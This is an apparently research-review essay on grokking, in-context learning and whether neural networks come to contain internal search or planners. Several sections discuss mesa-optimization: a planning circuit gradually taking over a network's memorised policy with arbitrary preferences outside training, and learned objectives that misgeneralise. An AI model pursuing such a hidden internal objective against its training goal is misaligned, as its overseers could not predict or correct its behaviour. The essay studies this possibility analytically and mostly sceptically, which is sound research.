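Weight norm can still matter without being the cause. When Truong and colleagues held it at fixed values throughout training, their networks grokked at each of them, only later when the norm was higher. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, tested the norm against the network's internal structure. Howe added a second training goal that pulled certain sums together inside the network, and varied only which sums belonged together:

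| Sums grouped by | Runs that generalised |
|---|---|
| Their true answer, a + b | 22 of 30 |
| The answer to a different problem, a − b | 14 of 15 |
| Random groups of the same sizes | 0 of 20 |
| No groups, but the same weight norm at every step as in the first row | 0 of 15 |

Grouping by a − b is wrong for addition, but it needs the same sines and cosines, which may be why it did no harm. Random groups can only be memorised. The last row is evidence that the norm alone did not produce the successes in the first row. Howe's method did not reliably help, though, because all ten ordinary runs generalised without any grouping. It also raised the weight norm, and some runs stalled.

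Other researchers describe grokking as a move from "lazy" learning, in which a network fits the data with the features it started with, to "rich" learning, in which it develops new ones. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) argues that large starting weights matter because they keep a network lazy, and that weight decay is not always needed to make it rich. According to *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), weight decay leaves a small error on the training data even after memorisation, and this error drives the growth of new features. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) calls the role of weight decay "somewhat debated", which still seems right. The accounts mostly agree that a general solution was available and that the network was slow to learn it, but they disagree about what makes the network stop relying on memorisation.

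### Rules, but no search

The experiments show that on small tasks with a compact exact rule, training can replace a table of stored answers with that rule, but does not always do so. Power and colleagues also tried x³ + xy² + y with 97 positions. Although the formula is short, their networks memorised the examples they saw and never generalised within the allotted training, even when given 95% of the table. Yet networks did generalise on a rule that sounds more awkward, "divide x by y if y is odd, otherwise subtract y from x". Evidently a short formula is not enough, and training must also be able to build the rule from parts that suit the network.

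The rotation algorithm performs the same fixed calculation for every pair of numbers and never tries out an option to see where it leads, so it is not a search. Its last step may look like one, because it scores all 113 possible answers and picks the highest. By then, however, the network has already computed the angle of the sum, and the scores only translate that angle into a symbol. If this counted as search, so would the last layer of every network that labels photographs. These tasks don't require search, because a single calculation gives the answer.

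## Whether grokking forecasts a planning circuit

Like the rotation algorithm, a planner is a compact procedure that can replace many stored answers. Some people therefore expect a network that has memorised a policy to switch to planning if training continues. The LessWrong user orthonormal argued this in *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* (2022).

The argument starts from a network that has memorised a very complex optimal policy for a richly structured environment. Suppose training also favours simplicity, and a small circuit forms that notices regularities in the environment and makes plans based on them. At first, its choices might match the memorised policy only in easy situations. Handing those situations to the planner would leave the network's behaviour unchanged and still make the network simpler, as long as

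bits for the memorised policy there > bits for the planner + bits to describe where it applies

A better planner would match the policy in more situations and so control more of the network's behaviour. Training would have selected it only for matching the policy, so its preferences in other situations could be anything.

The condition is harder to meet than this gradual takeover suggests, because the first handover must save at least as many bits as the whole planner takes. If each stored answer takes 60 bits and the planner reproduces ten of them, the handover saves only 600 bits, while the planner takes thousands. A planner could start small only if the network already had most of its parts for some other purpose.

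In a reply to the post, LawrenceC objected that the grokking experiments do not supply a mechanism for this, since their set-ups differ materially from language model training. LawrenceC took them as a hint about learning more generally: simple solutions that generalise often exist, but many parts of a network have to line up before they work, and weight decay and similar influences favour them once there is enough data. This reading seems safer. It gives a reason to expect general solutions eventually, but it applies to any compact method, whether or not the method plans.

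Another commenter quoted a draft of Davies, Langosco and Krueger's paper on grokking and double descent, which allows for methods other than tables and exact rules. In the draft, networks first learn heuristics, which are fast patterns that generalise well. They overfit a little later, and finally learn slow patterns that also generalise well. If planning is one of the slow patterns, it would have to displace heuristics as well as stored answers.

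### A break-even calculation for mazes

Suppose, for illustration, that storing the route through one maze takes 60 bits and that a planner able to solve any maze takes 10,000 bits. A table of routes for n mazes then takes 60n bits, so the planner is shorter once n reaches 167.

Now add a set of heuristics that takes 3,000 bits and finds the right route in 95% of mazes. The network memorises the routes for the other 5%, which adds 3 bits per maze on average:

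- Table: 60n
- Heuristics plus memorised exceptions: 3,000 + 3n
- Planner: 10,000

The heuristics are shorter than the table after about 53 mazes and shorter than the planner until about 2,333. At 167 mazes, where the planner first becomes shorter than the table, the heuristics take only about 3,500 bits. For a network trained on a few hundred mazes, a bias toward shorter descriptions would therefore strongly favor replacing the table, but with the heuristics rather than the planner.

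The network also has to record which mazes are exceptions. With a failure rate of 5%, this takes at least 0.3 bits per maze, which would lower the planner's threshold from 2,333 to about 2,130.

Leaving out that small cost, let H be the bits for the heuristics, P the bits for the planner, m the bits for a stored route and f the failure rate. Then:

heuristics beat the table when n > H / (m(1 − f))

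the planner beats the heuristics when n > (P − H) / (fm)

| Share of mazes where the heuristics fail | Heuristics beat the table after | Planner beats the heuristics after |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 mazes | never |
| 1% | 51 | 11,667 |
| 5% | 53 | 2,333 |
| 20% | 63 | 583 |
| 50% | 100 | 233 |

How often the heuristics fail hardly affects when the network should abandon the table, but it largely determines when a planner becomes worthwhile. The clock arithmetic experiments are about when to abandon the table. They could have the same results even if planners never became worthwhile, for instance because every maze was free of loops and the dead-end rule always worked. The network should skip heuristics altogether only if they fail on more than 70% of mazes, because the planner then beats the table before the heuristics do.

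In practice, training can also improve the heuristics, so the failure rate can fall. If every extra 1,000 bits of heuristics halves the failure rate, the planner becomes the shortest option only after about 21,000 mazes, instead of 2,333. Whether this ever happens on a real task depends on how quickly the number of bits needed for each further improvement grows. In the hash game, heuristics would hardly improve because the string shows no useful pattern.

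The calculation also applies when every training maze is new and the network therefore can't memorise exceptions. Its mistakes then add to the bits needed to describe the data given the model. If the network provides no information about a route, describing that route still takes about 60 bits. So variety favours planning over heuristics only if it produces cases that the heuristics get wrong.

### Forecasting when a transition comes

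A shorter solution may still be slow to learn. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) compared storage capacity with learning speed in small transformers that learned modular division. With a modulus of 97, memorising half the table takes about 31,000 bits. The networks could store roughly 0.785 bits per parameter, so about 39,000 parameters are enough. Many networks with more than enough capacity generalised without any delay, whereas they should have memorised first and grokked later if capacity were all that mattered.

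Song and Ye then timed memorising and generalising separately, using random labels to time memorising. Grokking began at roughly the network size where memorising became faster than generalising. Across ten dial sizes, this crossover size put the sizes at which grokking began in almost exactly the right order, but overestimated them by about 48%. The error changed with the task and the training settings, so each new setting would need its own calibration. Their fitted formulas also implied that no network would grok consistently on dials with more than about 168 positions. Some still did at 173, 181 and 191, but none that they tried did at 193, 197 or 199.

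The broadest attempt to predict the time itself is by Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*. It covers 384 combinations of settings for small networks without attention, on addition with 113 positions and division with 97. Of these runs, 356 finished and 297 grokked within 150,000 steps. For those 297, Kataria fitted the formula

T ∝ H^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64)

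where T is the step at which the network generalises, H is its width, D is the share of the table in the training data, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. The formula accounts for 73% of the variance in the logarithm of T (R² = 0.73). Allowing the settings to interact and adding a term for the task raises that to 82%.

Doubling the training data makes networks grok about four times sooner, while doubling their width makes them grok only 1.2 times sooner. The difference between the effects of data and weight decay is smaller than the exponents suggest. Over the ranges that Kataria tried, the formula implies that grokking time changes 11-fold with data, 9-fold with weight decay and 1.5-fold with width. Weight decay also affected whether networks grokked at all. Nearly all did at a strength of 1 or more, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1.

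When Kataria left out one level of a setting and predicted its grokking time from the other levels, the typical error was a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. For example, if a network groks after 10,000 steps when trained on 40% of the table, the formula predicts about 2,400 steps at 80%, and an error of 1.5 times would put the true figure at about 1,600 or 3,600. That is useful for planning an experiment, but the exponents may not carry over to other networks. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), which tests its theory mainly on one-layer transformers, derives a delay inversely proportional to weight decay (λ) and learning rate (η). Doubling weight decay would then halve the delay, whereas Kataria's formula predicts a reduction of about 36% in the time to generalise.

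The formula seems hard to apply to planning. D is the share of a finite table used for training, and chess has far too many positions to train a network on 30% of them. Kataria also fit the formula to hundreds of examples of the same transition, while researchers have no comparable collection of networks that switched from heuristics to planning.

Another approach is to watch a single network for signs that it will soon grok. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tracks a measure of a network's internal structure that explains about half the variance in the time left before grokking. On average, its predictions came within 20% of the true time about 12,000 steps in advance. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) uses a signal based on the shape of the loss around the current weights. On SCAN, a task that involves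 translating simple commands into sequences of actions, the signal rose before grokking in all 11 runs where the researchers could detect its onset.

A warning signal is useful only if it does not go off when no transition is coming. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this with runs in which the ability could not form. One of Howe's signals had seemed to predict grokking 34,200 steps in advance, but it gave false alarms in a new test. It had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training set-up.

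Howe had more success with the two-part mechanism for continuing repeated sequences, whose first part records the symbol before each position. In 30 small language models that differed only in their random seeds, the appearance of the first part predicted when the ability would appear. The models acquired the ability after 5,650 to 7,400 steps, typically 975 steps after the first part appeared. Training loss predicted the order in which the models acquired it equally well, but only 50 steps in advance.

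The method failed when Howe changed the artificial language so that the first part was useful by itself. The first part then formed in all ten runs where the full ability was impossible, and the method gave a false alarm every time. Also requiring an early sign of the behaviour removed the false alarms.

Anyone watching for a planner would face the same problem. A test that detects a map of the walls could give a false alarm in a network that uses only the dead-end rule. Howe notes that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor, and this seems true of planning in mazes or chess.

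### Delayed generalisation in language models

Language models usually see most of their training text only once, so it is not obvious that they should grok. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model. They counted a piece of training text as memorised once the model's loss on it became low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it on benchmark questions in mathematics, coding, common sense and a specialist subject.

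The model reached a low loss on different texts at different times, and its benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after it had memorised enough text. Mathematics and coding required many more memorised texts than the other two areas. Li and colleagues matched groups of training texts with similar benchmark questions and found that the scores for each group jumped some time after the loss on the matching texts levelled off. They call this local grokking, because each group has its own delay.

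The jumps are partly a result of how Li and colleagues grouped the questions. They sorted them by when the model began to answer correctly and consistently, so each group's score was bound to rise around that time. A low loss also does not necessarily mean that the model has memorised a text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss can be low on text the model has not yet seen, because the model can combine what it has learned from other texts.

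They also examined the model's internal routing. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, so each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. After the loss had levelled off, different texts came to use more similar sequences of experts, and the choice of experts changed more smoothly from layer to layer. Both measures had absolute correlations of at least 0.92 with benchmark scores. With at most ten checkpoints, however, almost anything that changes steadily during training would correlate strongly with a rising score. The measures also don't identify what the experts compute. Routing could become more orderly whether the model was learning better heuristics, exact rules or something like planning.

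Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether the effect comes from pretraining alone, and that Li and colleagues lacked the kind of held-out split used in grokking experiments. Muckatira and colleagues built one for grammar. Each test checks whether a model gives a higher probability to a correct sentence, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch", than to the same sentence with "sketches". They separated the tests by whether the key phrase (here "this sketch" or "this sketches") had appeared word for word in the training text.

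Small models reached 80% accuracy on phrases that had appeared in the training text before they did so on phrases that had not. For five kinds of grammatical rule, the main model's delay was usually 100 to 900 steps. Random splits of the same sizes did not reproduce the delay, but they don't rule out a simpler explanation, because phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words, which a model may learn sooner. The five rules are also a selected group, since only six of the 67 sets of tests met the researchers' conditions for measuring a delay, and one of the six showed none. The result is decent evidence that some grammar spreads from familiar phrases to unfamiliar ones during pretraining, but the delay is far shorter than in clock arithmetic.

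### Two-step inference

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) identifies the method a transformer learned for a task closer to planning than addition is. The researchers trained an eight-layer model on artificial facts that it had to combine. Given "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", for example, it should work out the year Barack's wife was born, in one forward pass, without writing down the middle step. A planner also has to feed the result of one prediction into the next.

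The main experiment used 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 single facts. The network trained on all of these and on about 274,000 two-step combinations. It fitted this data after about 14,000 training steps, but could then complete at most 9.2% of new combinations. It could complete almost all of them after roughly 50 times as many training steps.

Wang and colleagues explain the switch by counting stored facts, a real example of the break-even calculation. A network that memorises everything stores about 314,000 items. One that looks up the first fact and then the second needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items. The network generalised sooner when trained on more combinations per fact. With 18 combinations per fact, it got 96.7% of new combinations right before it had finished fitting the training data.

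Adding more entities did not help when the number of combinations per fact stayed the same. In clock arithmetic, the rule has a fixed size, so a long enough table takes more bits than the rule. Here the general solution consists mostly of facts, so it grows along with the table. A planner's model of the world might grow in the same way, in which case the fixed 10,000 bits in the maze calculation is too low for the planner.

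The network also generalised less widely than its near-perfect score suggests. Wang and colleagues had set aside 5% of the single facts, which appeared in training by themselves but never in a combination. Even after 2 million steps, the network could not combine them. Swapping internal states between runs showed that the lower layers looked up the first fact and the upper layers looked up the second, each from its own store. Training did not push the network to copy the set-aside facts into the upper store, so the second step failed. A version that shared weights between layers did better. A planner built like the original network could have the same weakness, and might predict an event correctly as the first step of a plan but not as the second.

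When the network had to compare two people's ages, it instead learned to look up both ages at once in the lower layers. Both lookups used the same store of facts, so the method also worked for held-out facts.

Wang and colleagues then made the comparison task resemble a search problem. They removed some people's ages from the training data and gave only comparisons between those people and others. Comparing two people of unknown age requires finding two other people who link them, each of whom appears in more than 900 facts on average. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading language models of the time, received the facts as text and scored 37% at best, while guessing would score 33%. The grokked network scored 99.3%.

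The model did so without searching for a link. It used the same circuit as for ordinary comparisons, because it had worked out most of the missing ages during training and stored them. It could then answer by looking up two ages and comparing them, even though the problem seemed to require search at run time. This would not have worked if every question had introduced new people, because the model could not have worked out their ages during training.

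## When networks learn a general learning procedure

In-context learning means that a network learns a task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. For instance, a language model can often translate an English word into French after seeing three other English words with their translations. If every input brings a new task, the network can't have stored what it needs in advance, as the network that compared ages did. It has to work out the task during the forward pass.

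Researchers often study this with linear regression, because they know the best possible method and can compare the network with it. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on problems with eight input numbers. Each task is a hidden list of eight coefficients, w, and the target is

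y = w·x + noise

Here w·x is the sum of each input times its coefficient, and the noise has variance σ² = 0.25. A sequence contains up to 16 examples from one task, and the network predicts each target from the examples before it. The researchers drew M tasks at random and trained networks only on those, with new inputs and noise in every sequence. They tested the networks on both the training tasks and new ones.

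### Choosing among old tasks or fitting a new one

Two methods are optimal here, under different assumptions. If every task is one of the M training tasks, the best estimate of w is a weighted average of them:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

A training task gets a large weight pᵢ if it fits the examples well. This is the memorising estimator. If tasks can instead be any list of coefficients drawn from a bell curve, the best estimate is ridge regression:

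ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X is the table of inputs so far, y is the list of targets and I is the identity matrix. When each input is a single number, the formula reduces to Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + σ²), which is the ordinary line-fitting formula with σ² added to the denominator to allow for noise.

Suppose the training tasks were lines with slopes −1 and 2, and the examples are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which lie on a line of slope 1. For the memorising estimator, the odds of slope 2 over slope −1 are about 160,000 to 1, so its estimate is 2. Ridge regression gives 2/2.25 = 0.89. More examples from the same line would bring the ridge estimate closer to 1, but the memorising estimate would stay at 2.

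With up to about 64 training tasks, Raventós and colleagues' networks behaved like the memorising estimator and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. The effect of training on more sequences reversed at a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Just below it, more sequences made the networks less like ridge regression, while above it they made them more like it. The memorising estimator has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, so something other than the loss must have favoured the general method above the threshold.

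Simplicity is a plausible explanation. Storing 16,384 tasks takes 131,072 coefficients, while ridge regression stores none. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, though it also made the networks less accurate. A smaller network had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. The networks also beat a version of the memorising estimator that blurred each stored task by the best possible amount, so they were not just remembering the training tasks imprecisely. When the researchers raised the number of inputs from 8 to 16 and then 32, the threshold only doubled each time, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the possibilities grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

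This resembles the 2019 diversity model's prediction that computation at run time replaces precomputed answers as tasks become more varied. But regression suits that model unusually well, because one short procedure is optimal for every new task and doesn't get longer as tasks are added.

### Predicting which strategy appears

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, treat the choice between the two strategies as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They studied linear regression, a classification task, and a task in which the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. In each, they compared a memorising estimator with a general one. Their formula for the odds is

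log(odds of memorising) = γN^(1−α) ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) log 2

- N is the number of training steps.
- ΔL is how much lower the memorising estimator's average loss is on the training tasks.
- K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and general estimators.
- α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the networks' behaviour. They set how quickly evidence builds up, how strongly complexity counts and how much the loss counts.

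The formula converts these odds into weights and predicts that the network's output will be the weighted average of the two estimators' outputs. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the general estimator has the larger weight. The fit term grows with N, so the memorising estimator's weight can eventually become larger.

For example, let α = 0.5 and γ = 1, with ΔL = 0.1 and a complexity term of 20. The network switches to memorising when 0.1 × √N = 20, at 40,000 steps. If more tasks raise the complexity term to 40 and cut ΔL to 0.05, it switches at 640,000 steps. A network trained on many tasks may therefore seem to have settled permanently on the general method when it has not yet trained long enough to switch.

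This reverses the order seen in grokking. In clock arithmetic, the general rule fits the training data perfectly, so memorising can't improve the fit. Here, knowing the exact list of training tasks does improve predictions on them. A preference for simplicity may therefore produce a general procedure early, and further training may then replace it with something longer that fits better. The same could happen to a planner if a large set of heuristics earned more reward on the training tasks.

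The formula fitted very well. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted its three parameters on 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, and used the rest to check the fit. The formula accounted for 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions for linear regression. The rank correlation was 0.97 in the urn task, and the average agreement was 0.92 in classification. All three figures are averages over 72 sets of 11 training runs, with different network widths, sequence lengths and task sizes.

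The measure of complexity is less convincing. For each estimator, the researchers took the Python code that computes it, plus any stored data it needs, such as the table of urns. They compressed the two together with each of four standard programs and used the smallest result. This measures the method's length in Python, but some operations may be much harder or easier for a transformer to implement than that length suggests. Without the exponent β, the formula penalised complexity far too heavily. In three of the classification settings, the researchers had to multiply the size of the general estimator's code by five to get a good match. The results are good evidence for some trade-off between fit and complexity, but weaker evidence that program length predicts which estimator a network uses.

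Larger networks also seemed less sensitive to complexity. As the researchers widened part of each layer, the fitted β fell and the networks memorised more. These results, from small transformers, suggest the opposite of what Hubinger had argued from double descent, which was that simplicity matters more as networks grow.

Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute that networks above the threshold only become more like ridge regression. In their own experiments, some networks that kept generalising moved closer to both estimators during training, but approached the memorising one faster. They suspect that all of these networks would eventually switch to memorising, though this might take extremely long training. If so, the threshold partly reflects how long researchers are willing to train.

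*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two accounts by identifying two thresholds in how varied the training data is. The first depends on speed, because more varied data slows memorisation while the general circuit still forms at about the same time. The second is probably set by the network's capacity to represent and retrieve many separate tasks. If so, a network trained on data between the two thresholds would generalise first and could still memorise the tasks later, while one trained above the second threshold could not memorise them.

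The strategies don't always simply compete. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a network that learned in context for a while, then moved to a hybrid of in-context learning and stored knowledge. The hybrid strategy seems to have helped the earlier in-context learning form.

### Next-token training as compression

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason why a network trained to predict the next item might favour simple explanations of its input. The network's training loss equals the number of bits needed to encode the examples one at a time, each with a model learned only from the earlier ones. This is much like the block-by-block count that Yang and colleagues used for image classifiers. A network that inferred an overcomplicated model from the first few examples would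 have a higher loss because it would predict the next one badly. Training across many tasks therefore favours networks that infer simple models when they have little data.

To test this, the researchers trained a second set of networks to reproduce the answer to an example already in the input. Both sets had to compress the examples into a short summary, so they couldn't look up the answer. The networks trained to predict new examples did better when the input contained few examples, but both sets predicted equally well when it contained many. When given 15 noisy points from a simple curve, the networks trained to reproduce answers fitted complicated curves that followed the noise.

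This argument is about the simplicity of the model the network infers from its input, such as a line through some points. The procedure that infers the model could take millions of bits to describe and still reliably find simple lines. So the result explains why in-context learners don't overfit much, but it gives little reason to think that training produces a learner that itself has a short description, which the compression argument for search requires.

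The same experiments also show a limit of learning in one forward pass. In one task, based on the code-breaking game Mastermind, the network had to infer a hidden eight-digit code from guesses and their scores. An ordinary network trained from scratch on the same guesses did worse than the in-context learner when there were few guesses, but better when there were many. Elmoznino and colleagues point out that gradient descent can run for as long as needed, while the in-context learner has only one forward pass. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, did worse on this task than a method that ignored the guesses and predicted scores from how often each score had occurred.

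### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

Knowing that a network's predictions match ridge regression doesn't settle how it computes them. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed that the network runs gradient descent internally. The idea starts from what a single step of gradient descent does. If a linear model starts with all its coefficients at zero and takes one step to reduce its squared error on N examples, its prediction for a new input x becomes

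prediction = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

Each example contributes its target yᵢ, multiplied by how closely its input xᵢ matches x. An attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, computes a very similar sum. It scores how well each position matches the current one, then adds up information from all of them in proportion to the scores. Standard attention also passes the scores through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. When they left out softmax, the researchers could choose weights that make one attention layer perform one step of gradient descent.

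A network with more layers can take more steps. For the three points on the line of slope 1, with η = 1, the first layer gives a slope of 0.67, the second 0.89 and the third 0.96. The slope exists only in the activations and disappears when the next input arrives.

Training produced this solution in the simplest case. The researchers trained a single layer without softmax on regression tasks with ten inputs and ten examples, using new tasks at every step. After they corrected for scale, the trained weights matched the ones they had derived by hand, and averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged. Both versions also failed in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps. The match was weaker in networks with softmax and other standard components.

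These networks had practised regression from examples, so it may not be surprising that they learned a method for it. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, instead trained transformers to predict the next state of simulated systems whose rules changed from sequence to sequence. In the simplest version, each state s is a fixed linear function of the last one, plus noise. The hypothesis was that the network fits a table of coefficients Φ to the states so far by reducing

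L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖next s − Φs‖²

Probes supported this. The first layer joined each state to the one before it, in effect building a set of training examples. Later layers held increasingly accurate predictions of the next state. As sequences got longer, the error of a seven-layer network fell almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the proposed algorithm, which the researchers had tuned for accuracy, not to imitate the network. These results are strong evidence of what the network computes, but less direct evidence of how it does so than the matching weights in the single-layer case.

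*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a simplified transformer learns to perform one step of gradient descent if its training data meet a certain condition, but that in general the trained network does not perform plain gradient descent on this problem. Whether training produces this algorithm therefore depends on the data, even in a very simple network.

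### The dispute over language models

*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) makes the much bolder claim that examples in the input affect a language model trained on ordinary text much as fine-tuning on those examples would. It describes in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. If this is right, the forward pass imitates gradient descent on the language model itself, not only on a small linear model inside it.

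*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with untrained networks, which can't learn in context. On a measure of whether examples and fine-tuning shift the attention layers' outputs in the same direction, the untrained networks scored slightly higher than the trained ones. A second measure gave mixed results. The researchers also identified a structural mismatch, since the update to an early layer in gradient descent depends on the layers after it, but information in a forward pass moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A version of gradient descent that respects this order matched in-context learning better, though the similarity was still low.

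In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested the language model LLaMA-7B. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but the model's answers changed considerably when the researchers reordered the examples in its input. Versions of gradient descent that can depend on order were still much less sensitive to it. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. It reached 42% accuracy at sorting news stories by topic with eight examples and 69% with 512, and the model roughly matched the higher figure with only a few examples in its input. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise a familiar task from the examples and then rely on what it learned about that task in training.

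This is a serious problem for the claim that in-context learning amounts to fine-tuning the whole model, but it doesn't exclude a smaller internal learner. Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned selected parts of single layers and again found a mismatch, but they couldn't test every possible part, and they call the equivalence an open hypothesis. A 2024 review, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, considers the evidence for an internal learner overwhelming on simple supervised tasks but leaves open whether training on text also produces one.

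### Optimizing a predictor is not planning

Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained networks mesa-optimizers, Hubinger and colleagues' term for networks that search using their own objective. The label fits in one sense, since the networks improve a predictor at run time without being programmed to. It is less clear that they search. The single-layer network applies a fixed formula, like the one for fitting a line, and never evaluates a candidate. A deeper network comes closer because each layer corrects the errors left by the one before, but it improves a single candidate without comparing it to others.

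None of these networks needs to plan. The options are coefficients, and the best ones are those that fit the examples already in the input, so the network doesn't have to predict what will happen after it answers. A human playing Mastermind chooses each guess for what its score might reveal, which takes some planning, but the network in the Mastermind experiment received random guesses and only had to infer the code from them.

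The weights also fix the objective. A user can change the examples, which changes the best coefficients, but can't make the network minimise its largest error instead of its squared error. The network is a general learner for one kind of problem, but unlike a retargetable planner, it can't be given a new goal.

A fixed internal objective can still go wrong in a new setting, and the transformers trained on simulated systems are a small example. The researchers gave them ordinary regression problems, written as alternating inputs and targets. The networks still paired every item with the next one, as they had in training, so they also used each target to predict the next input, although the two were unrelated. As a result, their error rose briefly before it fell, and they ended up with worse solutions than a method designed for regression would find. The networks had learned an objective that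 suited their training data, and they kept optimizing it when it no longer suited the task. The only harm was worse predictions, because the networks had no actions to choose.

### Extensions to sequential decisions

*Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies transformers that run temporal-difference learning in context. Temporal-difference learning is a standard method for estimating how much future reward to expect from each state. In a maze, it would move the estimate for one square towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next square. The paper proves that training on a simplified objective can find the attention weights needed for this, provided the tasks are varied enough. This is the closest of these results to planning, because the network estimates future consequences. If it also compared the squares it could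 move to and chose the one with the highest estimate, that would be a simple form of planning, but the theory doesn't cover this choice.

*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) studies networks that act, trained on a sequence of ten sets of tasks. More varied tasks helped the networks retain or improve their performance on the first set after they had moved on to the others. But with the most varied tasks, the networks stopped getting better at learning new sets. Transformers and recurrent networks showed the same pattern. If variety reliably produced a general planner, later sets should become easier to learn. The stall is therefore a reason not to assume that the sharp move to a general method in regression carries over to tasks with actions, though it doesn't rule out planning, since a planner might still need to learn how each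 new environment works.

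## What search costs a network with a fixed amount of computation

A short procedure can still take a long time to run. The compression argument is only about length, but a network that searches internally has to finish within the fixed number of steps in one forward pass. Ivan Vendrov argued in 2022 that this makes gradient descent much less likely to produce search than people commonly believe. Experiments on finding paths through graphs have since given some idea of how much search fits into a forward pass, and how much of that a network can learn through training.

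### Vendrov's objection

One of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it, checks whether it is in order, and repeats until it is. With ten different items, this takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. A slightly longer program that inserts each item into its place needs at most 45 comparisons. Programmers usually prefer short programs because their time costs more than the computer's. Vendrov thought this habit makes search look like a more natural solution for a network than it is.

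Training adjusts a computation of fixed size. In Vendrov's illustration, the network has at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. If it uses some of this capacity to generate and evaluate candidates, it has less left for a better direct policy.

A forward pass takes equally long whether or not the network searches, so search is a disadvantage only where a direct policy could make better use of the same layers. Vendrov expected this to be common, except on tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. A direct policy gains little from extra layers on those tasks, so a bias towards short programs could decide whether the network learns to search.

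Evolution produced human brains that plan by searching, but that doesn't necessarily count against Vendrov. Evolution could specify a brain only indirectly, through DNA, which put pressure on it to find short descriptions. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel and acknowledge that ordinary deep learning doesn't have one, because gradient descent sets every weight directly.

### Loops that the network has to write out

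Search is also less compact in a feedforward network than in an ordinary program, because the network needs separate weights for each round of a loop. An improvement to one layer does not carry over to the others, so gradient descent has to find each copy separately.

This can reverse the result of the compression argument. In the invented example of a single large maze, the path-finding program took 2,000 bits, so it was shorter than a list of turns once the route passed more than 2,000 junctions. Suppose each round of the program's loop extends the route by one junction, and the network needs 100 extra bits for each round. For a route with n junctions, the program then takes 2,000 + 100n bits and the list takes n, so the list is shorter for routes of any length.

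The result depends on how many rounds the search needs. If each round doubles the length of the route segments the network has worked out, 12 rounds are enough for 4,096 junctions. The program then takes 3,200 bits and is shorter than the list when the route has more than 3,200 junctions.

### Making search cheaper

johnswentworth replied that search need not be as inefficient as listing whole plans and comparing them. A good search needs heuristics to guide it, and there are general methods for producing them. The best understood is problem relaxation, which means ignoring most of a problem's constraints, solving the easier version, and using its solution as a guide to the full problem. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance that A\* can use as its estimate.

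Heuristics of this kind also tend to depend on the environment more than on the goal. Straight-line distance helps plan road trips between most pairs of cities, so a planner doesn't need a new heuristic for every destination. Search can also save work by storing solutions to recurring subproblems, and it can use the same general procedure for a problem and its parts.

In a comment on the reply, Vendrov conceded that general methods for generating heuristics were a strong argument for expecting something like A\* inside trained networks, despite the computation it takes. Vendrov thought the argument from subproblems was even stronger, but only for recurrent networks, which can run the same machinery again on each subproblem. Transformers, the most popular design, can't do this within a forward pass. Vendrov did not accept the compression argument, at least for networks of the time.

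Good heuristics reduce the number of rounds a search needs, which helps any network, but they don't let a feedforward network reuse its weights.

### Penalties on running time

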